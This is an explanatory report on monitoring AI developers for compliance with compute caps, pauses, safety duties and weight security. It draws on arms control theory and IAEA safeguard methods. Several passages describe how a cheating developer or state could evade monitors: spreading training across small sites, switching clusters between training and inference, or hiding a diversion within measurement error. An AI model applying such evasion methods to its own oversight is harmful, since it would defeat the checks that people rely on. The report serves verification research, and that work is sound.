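# How Much of an AI Developer's Work Must Be Monitored to Verify Compliance

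## What is monitored, by whom, and what coverage means

A company that builds advanced AI may promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, or may have to accept a legal limit on the size of the models it trains. Researchers have also proposed treaties that would bind states to hold the developers on their territory to agreed rules. Verification means finding out whether such commitments are being kept. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. Monitoring is the part that obtains the information. For example, a power meter can monitor electricity use, but someone still has to interpret the reading.

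The verifier is the outside party that checks compliance. It may be a rival state, an international body, a national regulator or an independent evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with some of the access its staff have. The monitored party is the developer, or the state that answers for it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the two sides the Verifier and the Prover. "Prover" fits because a state that keeps its word often wants others to know it. Developers rent many of their chips, so some of the records a verifier would want belong to the companies that rent them out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, notes that SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

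Checking usually starts from a declaration, the monitored party's own statement of what it has and does. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One counterpart is a hardware inventory for each data centre, which the operator would give the verifier in confidence. Another is the system card, a document on a new model's abilities, risks and tests that developers already publish voluntarily. The nuclear agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings on site and with open sources such as trade news and journal articles, looking for mismatches.

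### From the first experiment to the stored weights

Work on a model begins with experiments. According to OpenAI's September 2026 description of its process, researchers write code, run experiments, test improvements at scale and incorporate the successful ideas into a core training run. This stage leaves many traces, scattered across code repositories, records of thousands of short jobs, and bills from cloud providers.

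Experiments also account for most research computing spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent of $216 million at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent of $141 million at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates are very uncertain, and excluding one family of models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. The final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, a verifier who monitored only final runs would miss most of the research computing these companies paid for.

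In a large training run, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and a simple calculation gives a similar scale. The strongest models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the kind that Denain and Wu assume, might do useful work at 30 percent of that rate. The run would then need some 390,000 chip-days, or 4,000 chips for a little over three months.

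That much activity leaves physical signs as well as entries in the computer's logs. The chips draw high power for weeks, give off heat, and exchange data with one another at very high rates. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's account of a 2024 technical paper, lists power draw and bandwidth among the signals a verifier could use to classify what a data centre is doing. It also warns that if verifiers watch only the largest sites, a cheater has a reason to spread the run over many small ones.

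After the large run, developers fine-tune the model to shape its behaviour, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Much of this work consists of the model producing answers, as it does for paying users (inference), so it is likely to be harder to recognise from outside than the large run. Internal traces, such as the task sets, the scored attempts and the intermediate copies of the weights, are better evidence. Scale is no guide here either. Harack and colleagues point out that small changes to an openly available model can cost only thousands of dollars on consumer hardware.

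Staff may use a model long before the public does, and some models are never released. Inside the company, a model may write code or generate synthetic data for training its successor. Usage logs and staff accounts record this use, and chips run the inference, but there may be no sign of it outside the company. Once a model is released, anyone can question it and read its system card. This tells outsiders how the model behaves, which is weak evidence of how much compute or what data was used to train it.

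The weights are stored as files throughout. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the traces of a theft are indirect, such as an entry in an access log or an unexplained flow of data out of the building. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a given set of data.

### Four kinds of rule

The traces that matter depend on what the developer has promised. A cap on training compute, for example, forbids anyone to train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a cap through a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The verifier must then account for all compute above that threshold. The evidence is mainly how many chips were used, how fast they ran, and for how long.

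Counting chips is not enough to verify a ban on a type of training. For example, it cannot show whether a run obeyed the rules that Wasil and colleagues mention on which data or training algorithms a developer may use. A pause is the broadest such ban, since it stops all training, or all training above some size. According to UNIDIR, a complete ban in arms control is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single forbidden item proves a violation. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators in 1987 to abolish intermediate-range missiles rather than allow a few. An AI pause gets only part of that benefit, because the chips remain and keep serving users, and it is difficult to tell that permitted use from forbidden training.

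Developers may also have to follow stated safety practices. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. The evidence of compliance is in test results, internal documents and people's recollections, and the inspections that Wasil and colleagues describe would use interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Complying with such a rule does not guarantee safety. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier can establish that a model scored below a threshold on a test without knowing whether the threshold was set in the right place.

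The last duty is to keep weights secure. The verifier can inspect locks, access lists, network equipment and logs to see how well the developer guards the files, but these inspections don't establish whether a copy has already left.

A developer can break any of these rules in work it has declared or in work it has left out. For declared work, Baker and colleagues say the verifier must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared work, it must confirm that known data centres did nothing beyond what was declared, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A tool may help with only some of these tasks. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, provides raw evidence of how a cluster used its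 compute. Someone must still check that evidence against the rule, and the method does not cover chips the verifier does not know about.

Undeclared work is harder to verify than declared work because it requires proof of absence. A developer that opens a laboratory to visitors still cannot easily show that it has no second one. Harack and colleagues observe that accounting for chips helps because their number is finite, so the more chips the verifier can account for, the fewer remain for secret work. That reasoning fails if someone is making chips in secret.

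### Breadth, depth and timeliness

Coverage is how much of the monitored party's relevant activity the verifier observes. It has three parts. Breadth is the share of the relevant hardware, sites, projects or people that the verifier could observe. Depth is how much a single observation reveals about what was done. Timeliness is the delay between the start of a violation and its detection.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips and forty projects must keep every training run at or below 10^25 FLOP. One monitor sees only the power draw of each chip, while another reads all the code of a single project.

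The monitor with the meters has complete breadth but little depth. Energy use gives a rough estimate of the computation done, so if all 10,000 chips together did at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP since the rule took effect, no run on them can have broken the cap, whatever the code was. If the total is 2 × 10^25, the meter readings can't show whether the developer complied, because it may have carried out one forbidden run or several dozen lawful jobs. The work may not even have been AI, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

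The monitor with access to the code can see which training method the project uses and whether its tests match what the company promised. For verifying a ban on a type of training, or a duty to follow safety practices, this is far better evidence than any meter gives. But it covers only one project in forty. Breadth also depends on what is counted, since that project is 2.5 percent of the total but might use 60 percent of the computing. And because code in a repository shows only what the developer could have run, other evidence is needed to prove that the chips ran that code and no other.

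The two monitors are more useful together. MIRI suggests that if verifiers get temporary access to sample workloads at a data centre, they can learn which patterns of power use and network traffic go with innocent use, which makes outside readings of the remaining workloads much more informative.

Monitoring need not be immediate. The meters might report every second or once a year, and the code reader might arrive months after the run. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: the developer acts, it commits to an account of what it did, the verifier checks that account, and enforcement follows if needed. Verifiers generally want short gaps between these moments, but the monitored party may want long ones so that its secrets are out of date before anyone examines them.

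Coverage differs from certainty, which is how sure the verifier can be of its conclusion. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system installed on 80 percent of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the verifier should worry about the other 20 percent. They give no general answer, because it depends on what the agreement is for. A verifier could also monitor every chip and get only ambiguous readings. Two numbers express certainty more exactly. The detection probability is the chance of finding a violation of a stated size within a stated time, and the false-alarm rate is how often the verifier flags compliant activity as a violation.

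Enforcement follows detection and ranges from a diplomatic protest to sanctions. Good coverage cannot make up for a lack of enforcement. Detection and enforcement can be hard to separate in hardware. If chips run only with a licence, the check happens before the computation starts, so the verifier has less to look for afterwards.

### What verification is for, and why nobody watches everything

UNIDIR names three purposes of verification. The first is to detect violations, ideally early enough for others to respond. The second is to deter them, because a party that expects discovery is less likely to try. The third is to let a compliant party demonstrate its compliance openly and repeatedly, which calms suspicions that would otherwise grow. Krawec sees a commercial version of this last motive, in which AI companies might voluntarily report more about their models in the hope of avoiding stricter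 laws. UNIDIR also mentions that demonstrating compliance carries a risk, because a party that is cheating could use a clean inspection as cover.

Monitoring can deter violations without full coverage, because a would-be violator cannot know which part of its activity the verifier will examine closely or how long a secret will last. Each additional source of information the verifier has increases that uncertainty. However, deterrence works only if the violator minds being caught. Against one that does not, only early detection combined with some other means of protection helps.

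A verifier cannot observe everything. Harack and colleagues judge it impractical to record all traffic between the chips in a data centre, because the quantity of data might be enormous. They would instead record what enters and leaves larger groups of chips. Even with a complete record of what crosses a data centre's boundary, a verifier would not know everything that the data meant. Secrecy also limits monitoring, because evidence that a training run was lawful may also show a competitor how to repeat it. US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that successive layers of procedures made verification effective.

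UNIDIR notes that continuous monitoring of every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections work well enough at much lower cost. States have sometimes accepted almost no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

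Under the handbook's test, the monitoring system for an arms treaty is adequate if it has a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation in time to act. For AI, the coverage needed to pass this test varies widely between commitments. Monitors checking a cap on training compute can miss many small jobs, provided that those jobs do not add up to one forbidden run. If the commitment is to keep model weights secure, they cannot miss even one theft, because a single stolen copy is a significant violation.

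## Why dual-use technology is hard to monitor

AI chips are a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. The same data centre can train a model for a bank or for an army. This does not in itself rule out an agreement, because almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that every modern arms control agreement limits a military capability that has at least some civilian use. States have agreed to limit warships, aircraft and rockets, and have opened their nuclear plants to inspectors. The paper therefore examines why some dual-use technologies are so much harder to control than others.

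### Distinguishability and integration

An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to detect violations, but monitoring can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology's distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, while its integration determines how much harm that monitoring could do.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends partly on physical appearance, since a battleship does not look like a cargo ship. It also depends on whether production methods differ for the two uses, whether users deploy the products in different places or ways, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Slow conversion gives other states time to notice. When military and civilian uses look alike, rivals may see a state's activity without being able to tell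 that it breaks the rules, so they have to look more closely. In 1967, during negotiations over the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, an American official wrote that intelligence agencies could often locate a country's nuclear facilities, but that finding out what went on inside them usually required an inspection.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors are likely to learn things that the agreement does not cover. An inspector examining one type of drone may discover weak points in other drones built with similar parts, or see unrelated equipment at the same base. At a civilian drone factory, an inspector could learn how fast the country could increase military production in a war and which buildings an enemy should bomb to prevent it, and might also learn trade secrets. Nuclear technology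 is much less integrated, since reactors and warheads have only a few uses and are usually kept separate from other military and civilian activity. Even with complete access to a country's civilian reactors, an inspector would learn little about its tanks or aircraft.

The two features combine into four situations. Vaynman and Volpe sort the technologies into them as follows. Some technologies appear twice because they changed over time.

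| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Best prospects for agreement: space technology, 1957–1970; long-range rockets since 1970 | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear technology; chemical weapons; biological weapons, 1915–1953; long-range rockets, 1944–1970; firearms before 1840; hypersonic vehicles |
| High integration | States avoid or restrict inspections but need fewer of them: ships, submarines, torpedoes, aircraft, helicopters, airships, railcars, armoured vehicles, artillery, air defence, cruise missiles, explosives, machine guns, lasers; firearms since 1840; drones, 1982–2006 | The "dead zone", where agreement is least likely: cyber weapons; motor vehicles; biological weapons since 1953; space technology since 1970; drones since 2006 |

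The bottom-right cell is the worst case because the verifier needs to look closely and the monitored party cannot safely allow that.

### How well the record supports the argument

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform in the modern era. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which changed position, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they examined whether states reached an agreement, how they monitored it, and what the negotiators worried about. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and the other five are neutral.

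Some of the best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart, because the same two superpowers were negotiating before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Its satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Over the following years space rockets grew larger, while missiles moved into underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits during the 1970s.

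Space weapons became harder to monitor as the technology developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit but had no provisions for verification, because American officials were confident that they could recognise such weapons themselves. They had lost that confidence by the late 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites now supported both ordinary military operations and civilian shipping. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who considered it a civilian vehicle, struggled to find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

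Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the missile agreements to better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe say that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped. The first explanation suggests that verifiers should invest in better sensors, and the second that the parties could make permitted and forbidden activities look different, for example by keeping them at separate sites.

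The coding also has weaknesses. It was done by the same researchers who proposed the theory, and some of their decisions are debatable. Their summary table gives chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons the same scores: hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little used by armed forces, and closely related to products found throughout the civilian economy. Yet they put chemical weapons in the cell where inspections can work and biological weapons in the dead zone. These placements match the outcomes, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has no verification protocol, but something other than the scores must explain the difference. The chemical case is encouraging for AI because it shows that intrusive inspection is possible even in a large civilian industry with trade secrets to protect.

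### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman note that two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. They argue that rivals can fail to agree because letting inspectors in can be dangerous. Monitoring that proves a state is keeping its word may also help an enemy attack it or win an arms race against it, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. They consider the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

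The model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state offers a reward for compliance and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The first state weighs what it could gain from a secret weapon against the chance of losing the reward. Similar results hold when both states can arm and both are watched.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful secret weapon is worth 100 more to a state than being caught and punished. One period of work on it uses resources worth 5 and has a 10 percent chance of success, so the expected gain from cheating is 10 minus 5, or 5. The state also receives a reward worth 20 for compliance. It loses this reward if the weapon succeeds, because everyone then learns of it, or if the work fails but monitors detect it. If the detection probability is p, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9p. Leaving aside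 the model's small discount for delay, the state gains nothing by cheating if 20 times that chance is at least 5, which requires p to be at least one in six.

The required probability depends heavily on how quickly cheating succeeds. If one period of work had a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain would rise to 15, and p would have to be at least 69 percent.

That is the lower limit. There is also an upper limit, because each increase in openness may improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. At some point it would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep the agreement. The monitored state knows this and will not open itself that far. If intelligence gathering alone cannot reach the lower limit, an agreement is possible only when

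p_min ≤ p_max

where p_min is the lowest detection probability that deters cheating and p_max is the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. When p_min is 69 percent and p_max is 50 percent, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides, even if both would be better off with an agreement.

The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing useful to an attacker, an agreement would always be possible and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. How good it must be depends on the violation. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less careful monitoring than limiting it to none, because an extra weapon changes the balance of power less when the state already has a hundred. This is compatible with UNIDIR's view that a complete ban is easier to verify than a limit. Cheating is easier to recognise under a ban, but a single missed weapon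 does more harm, so the verifier has to be more certain of finding it.

The model assumes that monitors never mistake compliance for cheating, but Coe and Vaynman say that a high false-alarm rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state could be punished even though it complied. The model also leaves out the cost of employing inspectors and running their equipment, which they expect to be small compared with the cost of an arms race or a war.

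### What states have refused to show

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases illustrate the upper limit on monitoring. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size and number of their large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. The British Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed because it was sure of noticing large ones. Aircraft factories, however, could switch quickly from civilian to military models, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because it had let its military stocks run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors would have found no violation, but they would have learned that Britain could not fulfil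 its promise to defend France.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how easily a verifier can misread a refusal. The government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to concern for Saddam Hussein's security. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. But the same security service was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

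Negotiators can also ease the trade-off by redesigning the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on intermediate-range missiles should be able to visit almost any missile-related facility at any time. It later realised it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, which also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The Americans knew this system might miss some violations, but they accepted it because it was good enough to deter cheating and much safer for both sides.

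Coe and Vaynman selected these cases, so they cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreements. But the three arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and the archives contain many examples of officials explicitly weighing transparency against security.

### Frontier AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Verifiers would therefore need access to the systems' inner workings. But Vaynman and Volpe also expect so many military and commercial products to rely on AI that states will fear even limited access could expose much more than the system under inspection. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

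Many of the rules that developers might have to follow would separate permitted from forbidden computing, whatever its purpose. A pause on training that allowed companies to keep serving their customers, for example, would require verifiers to tell training from inference. For frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, the two are hard to distinguish in every respect. Both can use the same chips in the same buildings, with the same staff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a developer as dividing one stock of compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, also consists largely of generating answers, as inference does. An operator can quickly switch a cluster between training and inference by loading different software, without moving any machines. Power and network readings may help to separate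 some training from some inference, but the overlap between them and the ease of switching make this difficult.

Civilian and government uses of AI are also highly integrated. A large data centre may hold customers' data, the weights of unreleased models and work for several government departments. An inspector who examines one training run closely could also learn about other work in the same data centre. This would concern governments, and companies would also worry about their trade secrets.

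In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI applies the two concepts to foundation models, large models that can underlie many different products. ("GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology.) Hickey agrees that such models are highly integrated and usually hard to distinguish by use. For example, developers could adapt a model trained for medical diagnosis to sort casualties on a battlefield. But the difficulty varies with the stage of development. Of the three main inputs, Hickey rates data low in distinguishability and algorithms very low, and considers compute the most promising place to tell uses apart. Integration matters most once a model is in use. This suggests a verifier would do better to focus on the computing used to develop a model than on everything people later do with it.

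Another reason to be cautious about extending Vaynman and Volpe's findings to AI is that their data set does not include it. They deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that improve weapons without being weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They explain that most of the omitted technologies would have been hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that states had never agreed to limit them. But they add that states had little to gain from such limits. That will no longer be true of AI if governments come to see unrestrained AI development as a serious danger to themselves. The forecast for AI is a reasonable application of the theory, but none of the 29 episodes in the data set tests it.

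### Choosing something easier to recognise

Scholars disagree about which technologies have civilian and military uses that are easy to distinguish. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and gives AI the worst rating on all of them. It calls AI's civilian and military uses "inseparable" and AI software "unobservable". It rates nuclear technology as separable, because ordinary power stations use low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe, however, classify nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can produce material for either purpose.

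Both ratings make sense because they rate different things, the material and the plant. Distinguishability therefore depends on what a rule requires the verifier to recognise, which the people who write the rule can partly choose. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways to prevent a country from building nuclear weapons. A ban on producing the explosive material requires monitoring a few large facilities that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into weapons requires far more intrusive inspections, because inspectors must search many military bases for a small activity that looks like testing ordinary explosives.

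For AI, the equivalent of the large, slow facility may be the supply of chips. According to the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the researcher Mauricio Baker holds that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it focused on things outsiders can check, such as chips, and if the technical methods were ready in time. Verifying a limit on the number of chips in a country does not require knowing what the chips are for. A cap on the size of training runs applies to civilian and military models alike, so the verifier doesn't need to know a model's purpose. If total computing stays below the cap, the verifier doesn't need to distinguish training from inference either.

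Such a rule gives up some useful activity to make checking easier. Coe and Vaynman mention, for example, that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Nobody would then have had to decide whether a truck belonged to a farmer or an army. Building a mechanised force from nothing would also have taken longer, which would have lowered p_min. The inspections that made p_max a problem might have been unnecessary, because spies could have spotted any vehicle factory. But the loss to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A ban on all large training runs would do less economic damage, but it would still stop some work that nobody considers dangerous.

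The motor vehicle example also shows a difference between limiting chips and limiting runs. A state that must acquire chips before it can violate an agreement needs time to cheat, while one that already has the chips and is only restricted in how it uses them can start at once. In the numerical example above, doubling the chance of quick success raised the required detection probability from about 17 percent to 69 percent. A limit on how existing chips are used may therefore need much closer monitoring than a limit on the number of chips.

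Gan examines a proposal that combines the two, "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development for five years. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would carry out training runs only in audited clusters. Because the technology itself does not separate permitted training from prohibited training, this last condition does so partly by location. Any training outside an audited cluster would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inside the audited clusters, verifiers would still have to examine the work in some depth.

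Rules that are easy to monitor also have the drawback that rivals can keep competing in whatever the rules leave out. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, but other kinds of arming continued. A cap on large training runs might push developers to do many smaller runs or to get more from models they already have. This problem is less serious if the largest runs are the main source of danger.

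Counting can also expose a government's weakness. Britain was afraid of revealing how little it had, and a government with fewer chips than its rivals believed might have the same fear. Still, a chip count would expose much less than access to code or weights.

### Where the disagreement remains

Much of the dispute is about whether limits on hardware would be enough. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about rules that require outsiders to know what an AI system is for, while Baker is more hopeful about rules that require them to know how much computing took place. Both could be right, in which case states could verify a cap on compute but not a ban on particular military uses. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour instead of capabilities, so that monitors watch for the effects of an action. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after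 the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a rule against using AI in certain cyberattacks, but it would be of little use for a commitment to keep model weights secure.

Hickey's approach lies between these positions. According to the nuclear review, Hickey calls for making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart, so that future agreements can be verified. Hickey takes the 1987 missile treaty as a model and also proposes limits on particular weapon platforms that use AI, since these are physical objects that inspectors can recognise. Such limits might reduce military risks, but they would not restrict the developer that trains the underlying model.

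Others see the trade-off between transparency and security as less of an obstacle, or are willing to work around it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats it as a common criticism of arms control that negotiators have to deal with. It also warns that agreements without credible verification may add little security, citing the Biological Weapons Convention. If an agreement is too risky for now, the paper recommends that states develop AI cautiously and keep talking.

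Researchers also disagree about which drawback of monitoring matters most. Coe and Vaynman focus on the exposure of secrets and don't consider the budget, while Gan models the resources that monitoring consumes and leaves out the exposure of secrets. In Gan's illustrative example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a pause unsustainable from the first day. The example's inputs come from a scenario, so it doesn't estimate what a real pause would need, but it shows that expense alone could defeat an agreement. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the amount of nuclear equipment and infrastructure is small enough for states to consider inspection affordable, but it is unclear whether the same will be true of AI.

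Baker also points out that nuclear inspectors can do their work without seeing much of the valuable research behind the technology. A verifier that counts chips might be able to do the same, but one that has to check training methods or safety tests would need to see at least some of the research.

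## How nuclear and chemical inspectors decide how much to check

Nuclear inspectors don't have to check most of a country's research because their main job is to account for material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies UNIDIR's test of adequate monitoring in numerical terms. Its inspectors plan their inspections to detect the loss of a fixed amount of material within a set time and with a set probability.

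### A bomb's worth of material

The agency calls this amount a significant quantity. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the term as roughly the amount of nuclear material that makes it possible to build one nuclear explosive ("safeguards" is the agency's word for its checks). For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, can go into a weapon as it is, while low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first.

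The table shows these amounts, the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and the agency's usual goals for detecting a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days if already metal; 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
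| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The significant quantity is a planning figure and includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state that diverted slightly less than the significant quantity of 8 kg might still get a weapon.

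The timeliness goals roughly match the longest conversion times. The conversion times assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested the process and finished the other parts of the weapon. Under those assumptions, a state with plutonium metal could shape it into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month goal. Inspectors could therefore meet the goal and still detect the diversion only after the parts had been made.

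Inspectors rarely measure everything. For each group of similar items, they choose a verification level, commonly 20, 50 or 90 percent, which is the chance of picking at least one falsified item if a significant quantity is missing. They use a formula to calculate how many items to examine to reach that level. The inspector must also recognise the item as false. If the instrument detects the falsification only two times in three, a 90 percent chance of picking one falsified item becomes a 60 percent chance of detection. The agency also limits the false-alarm rate, generally to about 1 percent, because someone has to investigate every alarm.

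The agency used to apply the same checks to every plant of a given type, whichever country it was in. It now analyses the plausible routes by which each state could get material for a bomb and sets targets for detecting each step. The general method is public, but the documents containing these targets are internal, so outsiders can't look up the detection probability that the agency aims for in a particular country.

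### Balancing the books

Inspectors check for missing material in much the same way that an auditor checks a warehouse. They take what was there at the start of the period, add what came in and subtract what went out. This gives the amount that should be there now, and they compare it with what they find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

At an ordinary reactor, the fuel comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count, so the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an explanation. At plants that process powders and liquids, the operator has to weigh and sample the material, and every measurement has some error. Some material also sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so even an honest operator will rarely report exactly zero.

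Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,890 kg and ends the year with 600 kg. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

A shortfall like this means very little. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent when closing the material balance at such a plant. For a throughput of 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is a standard deviation, so a plant that had diverted nothing would still come up short by more than 80 kg in about one year in six.

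If inspectors want a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 186 kg appears to be missing. With that threshold, their chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg is about 1.3 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate. A thief would have to take 186 kg, or 23 significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 50 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, inspectors would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 0.04 percent of throughput.

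The 1 percent figure comes from experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But the same difficulty arises with uranium. At a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of uranium fuel a year at 4 percent enrichment, the expected uncertainty of 0.3 percent comes to 120 kg of uranium-235, which is also more than a significant quantity.

Taking stock more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the reprocessing plant did so every month, and the uncertainty stayed at 1 percent of the month's throughput, the chance of noticing a single theft of 8 kg would rise to about 13 percent. That figure is optimistic, because each stocktake adds its own errors. Twelve tests a year would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 11 percent. A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would again be hard to tell from measurement error. For this reason, the agency distinguishes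 between abrupt and protracted diversion, and it adds up the unexplained differences over several periods to look for slow losses.

A thief can also falsify the records instead of keeping the theft within the measurement error. The books then balance, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the containers.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Material accounting alone can't safeguard a large plant, so the agency adds other checks. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they have less need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements between visits. Together, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been.

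The agency also checks the plant's design. The operator describes the layout, equipment and flow of material, and inspectors confirm that the plant matches the description. They repeat these checks until they have confirmed that the plant is permanently out of use. Knowing the layout lets them place instruments where material would have to pass.

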